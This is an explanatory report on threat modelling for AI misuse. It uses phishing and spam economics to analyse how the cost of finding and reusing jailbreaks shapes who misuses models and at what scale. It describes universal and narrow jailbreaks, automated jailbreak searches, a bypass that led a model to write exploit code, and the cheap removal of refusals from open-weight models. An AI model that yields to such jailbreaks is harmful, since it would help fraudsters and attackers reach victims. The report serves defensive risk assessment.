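# How the cost of automating attacks should shape threat models for AI misuse

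## What a jailbreak is and why its cost matters

Companies that offer AI models to the public try to keep those models from helping people do harm. They train the models to refuse certain requests, run other software that checks questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to get harmful help. Some people get past these measures anyway, which takes a few minutes for some models and topics and many hours of expert effort for others. Anyone judging how dangerous a model is must decide what that effort implies about who will misuse it, and how often.

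A fraudster and a would-be attacker might both want help from the same model. The fraudster hopes to reach a million people with a false story about an unpaid bill. The attacker is planning a single grave attack, for instance with a chemical weapon, and lacks the knowledge to carry it out alone. OpenAI's safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model lists both planning violence and committing fraud as examples of harmful requests.

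Suppose that the model's safeguards take an expert forty hours to break, and that such experts charge $100 an hour. Either person would have to pay $4,000. For the fraudster, this is four-tenths of a cent for each person on the list, and eight victims who lose $500 apiece would cover it. The would-be attacker would spend the same amount on a single attack. The money may matter little to someone ready to spend months on the plan, but the work requires an expert, and a person who lacks the skill and does not dare to hire someone may well give up. They may also try another model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Leaderboard* that attackers stopped by one model's safeguards could shop around for a model that will help.

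### What a threat model states

A threat model describes who might attack, by what means, for what gain and with what harm. The fraudster and the would-be attacker need separate threat models, even though they use the same chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes threat modelling as finding a system's weaknesses and anticipating how someone could exploit them. Anticipating exploitation is harder to do well, because it requires claims about people the defender has never met.

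Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how specific such claims can be. Their attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count only attempts on which the novice spends more than two weeks. Changing any of these figures could make the same safeguard look much stronger or much weaker.

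Technical tests of safeguards usually don't estimate the likelihood of harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how much a system's safety behaviour degrades when an adversarial technique reworks a harmful request. It distinguishes this from risk, which it defines as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with its severity. Estimating that likelihood from a high attack success rate in a benchmark therefore also requires information about who would use the attacks and how often.

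A threat model also has to separate the harm that an AI model adds from the harm that would happen without it. The added part is usually called uplift, meaning what a model lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Researchers measure it by giving some people access to a model and others only a baseline, such as ordinary internet search, and comparing how well the two groups do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a March 2026 trial of this design, in which Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley had novices work on biosecurity tasks. The same paper notes that each common method of testing for misuse rests on its own assumptions about the attacker. A trial with novices, for example, would provide little evidence of what a trained chemist gains.

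### The main kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. The most basic is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Developers then add safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

Other safeguards act on the user's account. Clymer and colleagues include identity checks for new customers, bans for people who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and reports to the authorities in the worst cases. Their hypothetical developer also pays a bounty to people who report jailbreaks, retrains the model and classifiers every day on the ones it learns of, and buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay. OpenAI adds offline detection, a search for misuse that can happen after the conversation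 ends.

None of these measures is reliable alone, so developers combine them and hope that one will catch what another misses, which is called defence in depth. Open-weight models lose much of this protection because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's supervision. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that users can disable the classifiers and cheaply remove the trained refusals.

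### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Much of what the public knows about jailbreaks comes from red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

Jailbreaks differ most in how much they unblock. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains the differences in terms of the company's classifiers. Anthropic sets these to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within that margin. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, which may be harmful. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, so an attacker can reuse it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) compares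 a universal jailbreak to a recipe and contrasts it with a one-off toxic answer posted on social media.

Researchers define universal jailbreaks differently. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the fields they test, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the jailbreak must turn any question into one that gets the same answer a model with no safeguards would give. Two reports that a model "has a universal jailbreak" may therefore describe quite different findings.

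These distinctions had practical consequences in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and a hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company denied this was a real jailbreak. On June 12, after learning of a bypass found by Amazon researchers, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for all users until July 1. With that bypass, Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. If those tests are right, the safeguards had failed in a small way and the bypass provided almost no uplift.

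Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, reasoning that narrowness limits the attacker. This is convincing when applied to someone planning a chemical attack, who has many different questions to ask, but less convincing for a fraudster, who may need the model to repeat a single behaviour a million times.

The fraudster may also face weaker defences. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud and scams, although other safeguards may. On one model that Davies describes, the testers needed about five hours to break the protections against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break those against other harmful requests. The opening example gives both attackers the same forty-hour safeguard, which probably overstates the defence against fraud.

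### Fixed and marginal cost

The difference between the two attackers comes down to fixed versus marginal cost. A producer pays a fixed cost once, however much they produce, and a marginal cost for each additional unit.

Someone advertising a village fair might pay a designer a fixed cost of $200 for a leaflet and a printer a marginal cost of five cents per copy. Ten leaflets would cost $20.05 each, but ten thousand would cost only seven cents each, because the designer's fee is spread over more copies. If the organiser instead visits every house to talk about the fair for fifteen minutes, the leaflet's design hardly matters. Each visit takes as long as the first, so ten thousand visits would be impractical.

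The forty hours spent breaking a safeguard are like a designer's fee in that they are spent only once, provided the jailbreak keeps working after its first use. They matter a lot to an attacker with one target but hardly at all to an attacker with a million. If anything holds back the attacker with a million targets, it is the cost of each additional victim, which can't be inferred from the forty hours.

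### Finding the jailbreak and carrying out the attack

An attacker who misuses a model must find a jailbreak, or get one from somebody else, and then carry out the attack with the model's help. Software may be able to do one of these tasks even if a person has to do the other by hand. Much of the confusion about the cost of misuse comes from treating the two tasks as one.

The UK AI Security Institute needed more than seven hours of expert work, and a new method, to jailbreak one well-defended system, and expected that a novice would take far longer. Once an expert has found a jailbreak, though, a short program may be able to apply it to every later request. Clymer and colleagues require a universal jailbreak to be an automatic function, or one that a person can apply trivially, so any jailbreak that meets their definition takes almost no effort to reuse, however hard it was to find. A fraudster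 who has one, and whose scheme needs only written messages, can use software to do the rest.

A jailbreak can also be cheap to find while the attack it assists remains hard to carry out. Timm and colleagues ran an undirected automated search on several leading models and found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58. OpenAI has also found universal jailbreaks through automated red-teaming of its own systems. But someone who obtained a jailbreak at that price to build a chemical weapon would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

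Anthropic's draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks partly separates the two jobs. It gives one score for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and another for the effort of turning a known technique into a working attack. But the second score covers only the effort up to the first working attack, not the labour of attacking the next victim or the thousandth.

### The tempting inference

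Developers describe the strength of their safeguards mostly by how hard a jailbreak is to produce. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or, if universal, very expensive to produce. A later post from the company says that the classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". Readers could easily infer that if jailbreaks need skilled manual work, misuse will be rare and targeted. They would be assuming that because skilled people are few and their time is expensive, those people will save their effort for the targets that matter most.

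Clymer and colleagues propose a credible method that uses a similar inference. Experts first estimate how much time novices will spend on an attempt and how their chance of success grows with that time. A red team then measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. Adding those hours to the time a novice needs makes the novice more likely to give up before succeeding, which lowers the expected harm. This reasoning is sound for a lone person with one plan, and in that case all forty hours count as added delay.

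The argument works because it assumes that each attacker bears the full cost of the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues warn that people with no wish to do harm may find jailbreaks and share them, and that a universal jailbreak in the hands of novices would sharply raise the risk. They also consider this kind of argument difficult to justify where a small number of requests is enough to cause significant harm. In the case of fraud, jailbreaks could easily be shared this way, and a small number of requests could easily be enough.

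The difficulty of finding jailbreaks does not by itself show that attacks will stay small. Some may still stay small, for reasons that have little to do with the jailbreak. For example, a scam that takes weeks of conversation with each victim will stay small even if the jailbreak takes no effort to find, unless the model can also hold the conversations.

To test the inference, this report starts with phishing and spam, where the difference between scalable and non-scalable attacks is already familiar. The total cost of a scalable attack grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. The report then sets out the cost of misuse per victim and looks for the numbers that go into it: what finding a jailbreak costs, how long one lasts, how far it spreads, and how much labour remains after the model complies. It uses those numbers to assess which attackers remain, which of their costs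 a defender should try to raise, and how to rate a newly reported jailbreak. It ends with the limits of reasoning from costs.

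## How phishing and spam economics separates mass attacks from targeted ones

In 2010, nearly two billion people were online and most neglected basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper published that year by Cormac Herley of Microsoft, explains this by arguing that most people are worth too little to a criminal to justify the effort of attacking them individually. Over the next four years, Herley developed this idea into a set of conditions that distinguish attacks that can reach millions of people from those that can't. These conditions also matter for AI misuse, because a fraudster with a working jailbreak still needs victims who bring in enough money to cover the cost of reaching them.

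### Why most people escape harm

Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that most users can't have a persistent attacker of their own. Even if there were two million cybercriminals, two billion users would outnumber them by a thousand to one. So the model security engineers often start from, with one defender and one determined attacker, can't be true of everybody. In that model, the attacker keeps trying until something works, so the defender has to block every possible attack.

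*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) describes why an attack that works on one person can lose money when tried on a crowd. Some people use their dog's name as a password, so knowing the name may occasionally open a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

The same caution applies to demonstrations with AI models. A red team may show that a jailbroken model can help rob one carefully chosen person. That proves the attack is possible, but a criminal who wants an income needs it to be profitable on average.

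### The profit condition and the test for scale

Herley's 2014 paper states this requirement as a formula. If G is the gain from an attack and C is its cost, a criminal who is in it for money needs

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain over all attacks, including those that fail. Suppose that an attack costs $5 per person and brings in $200 from one person in fifty. The average gain is $4, so the attacker loses a dollar on each attempt, even though every success looks like a large profit.

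The cost of an attack includes finding victims and turning access into money, and the second is often harder. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers they discover, so a thief with a stolen bank password usually needs a "money mule", a person who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before banks start reversing the payments. Herley argues that the supply of mules, rather than the supply of passwords, limits this kind of theft, which would explain reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

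Herley argues that the cost of attacking people still matters, even though computers have made it very low. If attacks were free, criminals would attack every target continuously, and spam would crowd out all other traffic. Under the formula, cost stops limiting the attacker only if it is zero or the gain is unlimited. The gain may be close to unlimited for attackers who don't seek money.

The next step is to ask how the cost grows with the number of people attacked, N. Herley calls an attack scalable if

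C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

which means that attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Phishing and other attacks that spread by spam are the standard examples, along with viruses and worms. All other attacks are non-scalable, and their cost grows in proportion to the number attacked: C(N) ∝ N.

An attack is non-scalable if any step takes effort for each target. Reading someone's screen over their shoulder is non-scalable because getting close to a million people takes far more effort than getting close to one. An email that draws on research about its recipient is also non-scalable. Most types of attack are non-scalable, but nearly all the attacks that ordinary people see are of the few types that scale.

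The $4,000 jailbreak from the opening example could be used in either kind of attack. If each message costs a tenth of a cent, reaching 100,000 people costs $4,100 in total and reaching 200,000 costs $4,200. If each person also requires $10 of labor, the totals rise to about $1 million and $2 million.

Scalable attacks reach millions of people, so they can't go unnoticed. They alert defenders and attract imitators, who compete for the same victims. Herley concludes that everyone needs protection against scalable attacks, and that defenders who want to ignore some threats should choose them from the non-scalable ones.

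### Why targeted attackers need visible and concentrated value

The 2010 paper compares two attackers who spend the same amount. One attacks en masse and reaches Ns people. The other works on each target individually and reaches only Nn. An attacker's revenue is the number of people attacked, multiplied by the yield Y (the share who fall for it) and by the average value V taken from each victim. To earn as much as the mass attacker, the targeted attacker needs

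Yn/Ys ≥ (Ns/Nn) · (Vs/Vn)

Slides from TU Dresden on Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* compare the reach of mass and targeted attacks, using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign broke even, a targeted attacker with the same budget who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each person would reach 386 people. The mass attacker reaches about 900,000 times as many.

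Better persuasion alone can't make up for how many fewer people a targeted attack reaches. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% for personalised ones. Personalisation therefore multiplied the yield by four and a half, but a targeted attacker may need a factor of many thousands. The attacker has to make up the rest by taking more from each victim. If the mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, but the targeted attacker takes 1,000 times as much from each victim, a tenfold advantage in yield is enough.

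The targeted attacker can only do this if value is concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. If every account held $500, no account would be a better target than another. If one account in a thousand held $500,000 but nothing revealed which one, the attacker would have to break into all of them to find it. Wealth and fame are concentrated and often visible, but few people have either. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. Even if the true share is several times larger, a targeted attacker does best by ignoring most of the population.

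This reasoning applies only to work the attacker has to repeat for each target, not to the one-off work of finding a reusable jailbreak.

Herley's comparison also assumes that a targeted attacker could switch to mass attacks. In a 2010 talk, he said that a targeted attacker who can't match the returns of scalable attacks "should change tactics" (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, 2010). That advice is good only if mass attacks can still make money.

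### How victim density limits an attacker

Viable victims are hard for attackers to find, even when some of them are very profitable. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, models this as a problem of telling two groups apart. Of N people, M are viable, meaning that attacking any of them yields a net profit of G. Attacking anyone else loses the cost of the attack, C. The share of viable people, d = M/N, is the victim density.

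The attacker can't see who is viable but can guess from clues such as a person's address or job. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable people whom the attacker attacks. The false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable people whom the attacker attacks by mistake. The expected return is then

(d·tp·G − (1−d)·fp·C)·N

The first term is the profit from viable people and the second is the money wasted on everyone else.

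An attacker who attacks everybody has tp and fp both equal to 1. The return is positive only if d·G is greater than (1−d)·C, which rearranges to

d > C/(G+C)

If 1% of people are viable targets, each success has to cover the cost of 99 failures, so the gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of an attack. When an attack costs almost nothing, as with spam, attacking everyone is profitable even if very few people are viable targets, so the attacker has no reason to be selective.

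An attacker who can't afford to attack everybody ranks people by how promising they look and attacks those above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff brings in more viable people, but it brings in non-viable people at an increasing rate. The most profitable cutoff is the point at which the last people added only just pay for themselves. In Herley's notation, it is where

dtp/dfp = ((1−d)/d) · (C/G)

The left side is the rate at which tp rises as fp rises, so it measures how well the clues separate viable people from the rest at the cutoff. When the density of viable people falls tenfold, the right side grows at least tenfold, and the attacker can profitably pursue only people whose clues are at least ten times as strong as evidence that they are viable.

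A fall in density therefore reduces both the number of viable people and the share of them that the attacker can profitably pick out. The table is for an attacker whose gain is 20 times the cost of an attack and who, given one viable and one non-viable person, ranks the viable one higher 95% of the time. The shares are Herley's, and the last column is each share multiplied by the density.

| Viable people in the population | Share of them attacked | Victims per million people |
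|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68.3% | 6,830 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30.1% | 301 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.5% | 6.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.61% | 0.06 |

The first tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims by a factor of 23, the next by 46 and the last by 107. With a less discerning attacker, who ranks the pair correctly 90% of the time and gains 100 times the cost, a fall from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold. An effect this large applies only to very rare victims. Even before that fall, the attacker would find only a handful in a population of 200 million. The effect is smaller where victims are common. In another of Herley's examples, a fall in density from 10% to 1% cuts the number of victims 24-fold.

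The exact figures depend on an assumption about how the clues are distributed. They also overstate how well a real attacker would do, because the attacker in the model already knows the density, the gain and the best cutoff. A real attacker has to learn these by trial and error. Learning to recognise viable people takes many examples of them, which are hardest to collect when viable people are rare. The attacker may also run out of money before succeeding at all. If one attack in a thousand succeeds and each costs $20, a budget of $10,000 pays for 500 attacks, and there is about a 60% chance that all of them fail.

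#### Why an implausible email helps the scammer

Herley also uses the model to answer the question in the paper's title. In the "Nigerian" scam, an email offers the recipient a share of a fortune in return for help moving it, and the scammer asks for payments along the way. On a website that collects such emails, Herley found that 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and 34% named another West African country. Many people know the Nigerian story is a scam, so a different country would seem a better choice.

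But sending the email costs almost nothing, and most of the work begins when somebody replies. The scammer then has to correspond with that person, perhaps at length, and earns nothing from anyone who becomes suspicious before paying. A believable email would attract many such people. An absurd one acts as the model's cutoff by driving them away at the start, so those who reply are mostly the few who may go on to pay.

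Herley inferred this from the wording of the emails and did not test whether a more plausible version would earn less. The explanation does fit how the scam works, since it starts as a scalable attack and becomes non-scalable once the victim answers.

One defence is to lower the density of viable victims among the replies to scam emails. Hobbyists called scam-baiters already do this by replying with no intention of paying. In the 2014 paper, Herley proposes fake online bank accounts for the same purpose. When viable victims are already rare, a modest number of decoys could make the scam unprofitable.

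### What a mass attack earns

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) provides some of the best evidence on mass attacks. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet, which is a large group of infected computers that criminals used to send spam. They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders to the computers sending the emails, and altered the orders so that the links in the emails led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. People received the same spam they would have received anyway, and the researchers could count how many responded.

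Their main campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days the computers tried to send 347,590,389 of these emails. Mail servers accepted roughly 83 million, and 10,522 people visited the site. Only 28 tried to buy something, about one for every 12 million emails. The researchers counted a click on the checkout button as a sale, without taking any payment, and estimated the revenue at $2,731.88.

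The campaign's revenue came to about $8 per million emails. The retail price for sending spam was then a little under $80 per million, so anyone who hired a spammer for this campaign would have paid more than $25,000 to earn less than $3,000. The seller would also have had to share that revenue with the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues calculate that, after an even split, sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be worthwhile.

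Storm's operators kept sending the emails anyway. The researchers think the operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so did not pay the retail price. In that case, their main cost was building and maintaining the botnet, perhaps the wages of two or three good programmers, which would hardly change with the number of emails. From a study of about 1.5% of the network, the researchers estimate that the whole campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million a year. They warn that this is an extrapolation from 28 sales in one campaign, and they caution against applying their response rates to other kinds of spam.

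The finding supports Herley's account, since a business with such a tiny yield can survive only if another million emails cost almost nothing. But spam bought by the million fails his test for scale, because twice as many emails cost twice as much. Herley notes that any cost that grows in proportion to N will make an attack fail the test, yet nobody would call a campaign of 350 million emails targeted. For a threat model, the cost per person is a better guide than how total cost grows with N. At $80 per million, an email costs less than a hundredth of a cent, which was still too much for this campaign to make a profit.

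### What hand-worked attacks cost

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) examines criminals who break into email accounts and exploit them by hand. The researchers, most of them at Google, used the company's records from 2011 to 2014 and found an average of nine such hijackings per million active users per day. They describe manual hijacking as orders of magnitude less common than automated hijacking but far more harmful to each victim.

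The hijackers seem to have obtained most passwords by phishing, which scales well. After logging in, they spent three minutes on average judging what the account was worth, usually by searching the mailbox for terms such as "wire transfer" and "bank". They abandoned accounts that looked unpromising and spent another 15 to 20 minutes trying to make money from each of the others, most often by writing to the owner's contacts with a story about being robbed abroad and asking for a loan.

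This is close to what Herley's model predicts. The hijackers put human effort only into accounts that had passed a quick test, and that effort limited their output. A worker who needs three minutes per account can check at most 160 in an eight-hour day, even without exploiting any. The researchers briefly watched five hijackers, who worked like office staff. They started at the same hour each day, stopped together for lunch and mostly took weekends off.

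The study also complicates the theory in two ways. First, hijackers did not need to see an account's value from outside, because they could phish passwords with little effort, look inside the accounts and then choose. Second, organised manual work reached a substantial number of ordinary people. Nine cases per million users per day adds up to about 3,300 per million in a year, or one user in 300, if each case affects a different person. The number of people seriously harmed was lower, because some cases ended before the hijacker had fully exploited the account.

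Attacks on one named person are much rarer than mass attacks. Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019), in *Hack for Hire*, posed as customers and approached 27 services that offered to break into email accounts. The researchers invented the targets and created Gmail accounts, websites and Facebook pages for them. Only five services made a real attempt. Ten never replied, others turned the job down, and three appeared to be scams that took the order and did nothing.

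Mirian reports in a later article, also called *Hack for Hire*, that the services that did try sent, on average, ten messages over 25 days, posing as Google, a bank, a government office or an associate of the target. Three services logged in to a target's account. The researchers played the victims and decided when to give up a password, so these results do not show how often the services would succeed against real people.

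Advertised prices ran from $23 to $500, but the price often rose once the work began. One service advertised $123 and charged $383. Another raised its advertised price for a Gmail account from about $125 in 2017 to about $400 by the time of the study. Mirian and colleagues take this increase as a sign that stronger protections deter attackers. At the retail price that Kanich and colleagues cite, $300 would have bought almost four million spam emails.

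Google then searched its records for traces of the software that the successful services used to log in. It found 372 targeted accounts over seven months of 2018, about one in a million users. The true number must be higher, since the search missed people who received the emails and ignored them. By comparison, ready-made phishing kits affected more than 12 million users a year.

The contrast fits the theory, but high cost may not be the only reason for it. Mirian suggests that demand is also limited, and few people may want to read a particular person's email badly enough to hire a criminal. A customer who does already knows whom to attack, so the criminal doesn't have to find viable victims. The study is therefore better evidence of the price of attacking a particular person than of how criminals choose their targets.

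### When hand work reaches a mass scale

Pig butchering, a fraud named after the practice of fattening a pig before slaughter, is the hardest case for Herley's argument. A scammer contacts a stranger, often through a dating app or a text message apparently sent to the wrong number. The scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months, then persuades the victim to invest in cryptocurrency on a fake trading site. The site shows large profits, the victim deposits more, and the scammer keeps the money.

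Pig butchering is non-scalable by Herley's definition because, like the Nigerian scam, it follows a low-effort first contact with long manipulation. It should therefore have stayed small, but the FBI recorded more than $5 billion in reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, a category that includes pig butchering, for 2024. By comparison, Herley's 2014 paper cites an estimate of $10 million a year for worldwide revenue from the "stranded traveller" scam, the kind of plea for a loan that the email hijackers sent.

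Part of the explanation is cheap or forced labour. Criminal groups run compounds in Southeast Asia where many workers have been trafficked and guards stop them from leaving. The UN Human Rights Office estimated in 2023 that such groups might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia.

By Herley's formula, cheaper labour makes it profitable to approach many people whom a scammer paying ordinary wages would have to leave alone. Suppose a worker has to talk to someone for ten hours before learning whether that person will pay, and each victim who pays brings a net $10,000. If an hour of work costs $7.25, each conversation costs $72.50, and the scam is profitable only if more than one person in 139 will pay. If an hour costs $1, about one in 1,000 is enough.

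The high gain per victim also matters. Pig butchering can take a person's life savings, and cryptocurrency transfers are hard to reverse, which removes much of the need for money mules. With gains this large, the fraud might be profitable even if it paid workers ordinary wages, though on a smaller scale. The scammers also don't need to know in advance who has money, because they can find out in conversation.

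The premise that individual attention costs too much to spend on ordinary people fails. Herley's profit condition still holds, and costs still grow in proportion to the number of people attacked. But if each additional worker brings in more than they cost, the attack can grow until it runs out of workers or viable victims.

Herley's advice to change tactics fails here for a related reason. He assumes that a targeted attacker would earn more by putting the same resources into mass attacks. But all the world's spammers together take in only tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the 2014 paper, and running a botnet takes a few programmers rather than a hundred thousand people who can hold a conversation. Someone who controls that much labour earns more by using it on individual victims.

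A threat model that classes an attack as non-scalable therefore still needs estimates of what an hour of the required labour costs and how much an ordinary victim can lose. The compounds use coercion to lower the cost of labour, and AI models that can hold the conversations could lower it further.

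## Working out the cost of misuse per victim

Herley's profit condition, that the average gain must exceed the cost, also applies to someone who misuses an AI model to make money. But part of the cost is new, because the attacker has to get past the model's safeguards, perhaps many times.

Suppose that a working jailbreak costs F to find and works L times before it fails. Each use then carries a share of the discovery cost, F/L. The attacker also pays c for the use itself, which covers the provider's fee and any accounts lost to bans. If one answer from the model is enough to attack m people, the attacker can divide these costs by m. Finally, the attacker spends t on each person outside the model, for example on sending a message or turning a stolen password into money. Together these give

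cost per victim = (F/L + c)/m + t

The formula is this report's own, adapted from Herley's account of phishing and spam. "Victim" here means anyone the attacker targets, including people who ignore the message, so the gain, like the cost, is an average over all of them. If one person in a thousand loses $500, the expected gain is 50 cents per victim, and the attack pays only if it costs less than that per victim.

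*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model for hacking. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a software vulnerability and working out how to exploit it. An attacker with high upfront costs therefore has to spread them over many victims, unless a few victims are very profitable. This would explain why criminals neglect software with few users. Attacking a program with 10,000 users probably takes less work than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. A jailbreak is also an upfront cost, but it may stop working partway through the attack, which is why the formula needs L.

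F has to include failed attempts. If each attempt costs $20 and one in fifty succeeds, a working jailbreak costs $1,000 on average. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, describes a search for software flaws with a similar cost per attempt, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model made about 1,000 attempts for less than $20,000 and found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Vauda argues that at such prices, the number of attempts an attacker can afford is what matters. However, more attempts don't help if the chance of success is zero.

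The formula also turns hours of work into dollars. Carlini and colleagues do the same and admit this is a simplification. The conversion fails for attackers who can't safely hire an expert.

Dividing F by L assumes the attacker keeps using the jailbreak until it fails. An attacker who uses it only ten times has to divide F by ten, even if it would have worked 100,000 times.

### Four invented cases

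The figures in this table are invented. A hand-made jailbreak takes forty hours at $100 an hour, and each use costs ten cents. The table includes only the costs of using the model, so t is zero.

| Case | F | L | m | Cost per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made jailbreak that soon fails, new answer for each victim | $4,000 | 10 | 1 | about $400 |
| Hand-made jailbreak that lasts, new answer for each victim | $4,000 | 100,000 | 1 | $0.14 |
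| Hand-made jailbreak that works once, one answer copied to a million people | $4,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | $0.004 |
| Cheap jailbreak that soon fails, new answer for each victim | $330 | 10 | 1 | about $33 |

The same forty hours of work can cost the attacker anywhere from less than half a cent to $400 per victim. If the expected gain is 50 cents per victim, the attack makes money with the long-lived jailbreak or the copied answer and loses money in the other two cases. Finding jailbreaks for $330 instead of $4,000 cuts the cost per victim by a factor of twelve, but it is still more than 200 times as high as with a long-lived $4,000 jailbreak.

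Whether a cost deters attackers depends on how much they stand to gain. Even $0.004 per victim is too much for some attackers. It comes to $4,000 per million people, while the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam earned about $8 per million emails. But $400 would hardly deter a successful ransomware gang, which locks up an organisation's files and demands payment to release them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that a ten-person gang makes 200 attacks a year, that 6.4% succeed, and that each success brings in $165,000. The expected gain is then about $10,600 per attack, so a jailbreak cost of $400 would take less than 4% of it.

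### When a hand-made jailbreak keeps misuse small

An attacker can reach m·L people with one jailbreak, so the discovery cost per victim is F/(m·L). Finding the jailbreak is a fixed cost up to that number of victims. Beyond it, the attacker has to find more jailbreaks, so the total discovery cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of victims.

Suppose that a fraudster wants to attack 10,000 people and needs a new answer for each. If a jailbreak lasts for ten uses, the fraudster needs a thousand of them, which take 40,000 hours of expert work (about twenty years for one person working full time) and cost $4 million. Attacking 20,000 people would cost $8 million. If a jailbreak lasts for 100,000 uses, one is enough. Attacking the first 10,000 people then costs $5,000, and attacking the next 10,000 costs another $1,000.

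Having to craft a jailbreak by hand therefore prevents misuse from scaling only if the jailbreak is narrow or short-lived and every victim needs fresh help from the model. If either condition fails, the attacker can spread the forty hours over many victims.

L should count only the uses that help with a particular attack, so the same narrow jailbreak can have a small L for a complicated plan and a large L for a fraud that repeats a single behaviour.

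The number of victims per output, m, is partly the attacker's choice. Until recently, as Carlini and colleagues point out, attackers could almost never tailor attacks to large numbers of victims, because tailoring took human work. A model can do the tailoring, but the attacker then needs at least one output for each victim, so m falls to one or below and the costs of using the model matter again.

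The cost per victim can be low. Carlini and colleagues had models search the Enron emails, a public collection of half a million messages from 150 employees, for passwords and other secrets. The cheapest commercial models cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. An ordinary search tool cost $1.50, about a cent per employee, but found only half as many passwords. The researchers estimated that a model was the better choice for a criminal who could get more than 40 cents for a password.

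### Which cost dominates in four kinds of misuse

A phishing template is the simplest case. The model writes one message and the fraudster sends it to a million people, so even a $4,000 jailbreak adds only 0.4 cents per recipient. Most of the remaining cost lies outside the model, in exploiting what victims give away. If one recipient in 10,000 gives up a password and turning it into money costs $100, that adds one cent per recipient, two and a half times as much as the jailbreak.

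The fraudster may also not need the model. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied discussions on underground cybercrime forums and found that most cybercriminals still rely on ready-made scripts and templates. A jailbreak is worth paying for only if using the model earns the fraudster enough extra to cover its price.

Defenders can recognise an identical message sent to a million people, but Hughes and colleagues point out that text written by AI can vary much more. With the long-lived jailbreak from the table, writing a new message for every recipient would cost 14 cents each, which is too much for most mass fraud. Writing a new version for every thousand recipients would cost about a hundredth of a cent per recipient. A fraudster can therefore vary the message a good deal and still send it to a large number of people.

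A live scam conversation is at the other extreme, because each victim takes many answers. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the early part of romance-baiting, their name for pig butchering, in conversations that lasted seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day. At 40 turns a day, half of them the scammer's, a week takes 140 answers, so m is about 0.007. Real conversations often last much longer.

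At ten cents per answer, using the model for that week would cost $14. A jailbreak that lasted for 100,000 answers would add $5.60. One that lasted for only ten would add $56,000, because the scammer would need fourteen jailbreaks for each victim. Making jailbreaks fail quickly could therefore end this kind of misuse, but only if the scammer needed a jailbreak.

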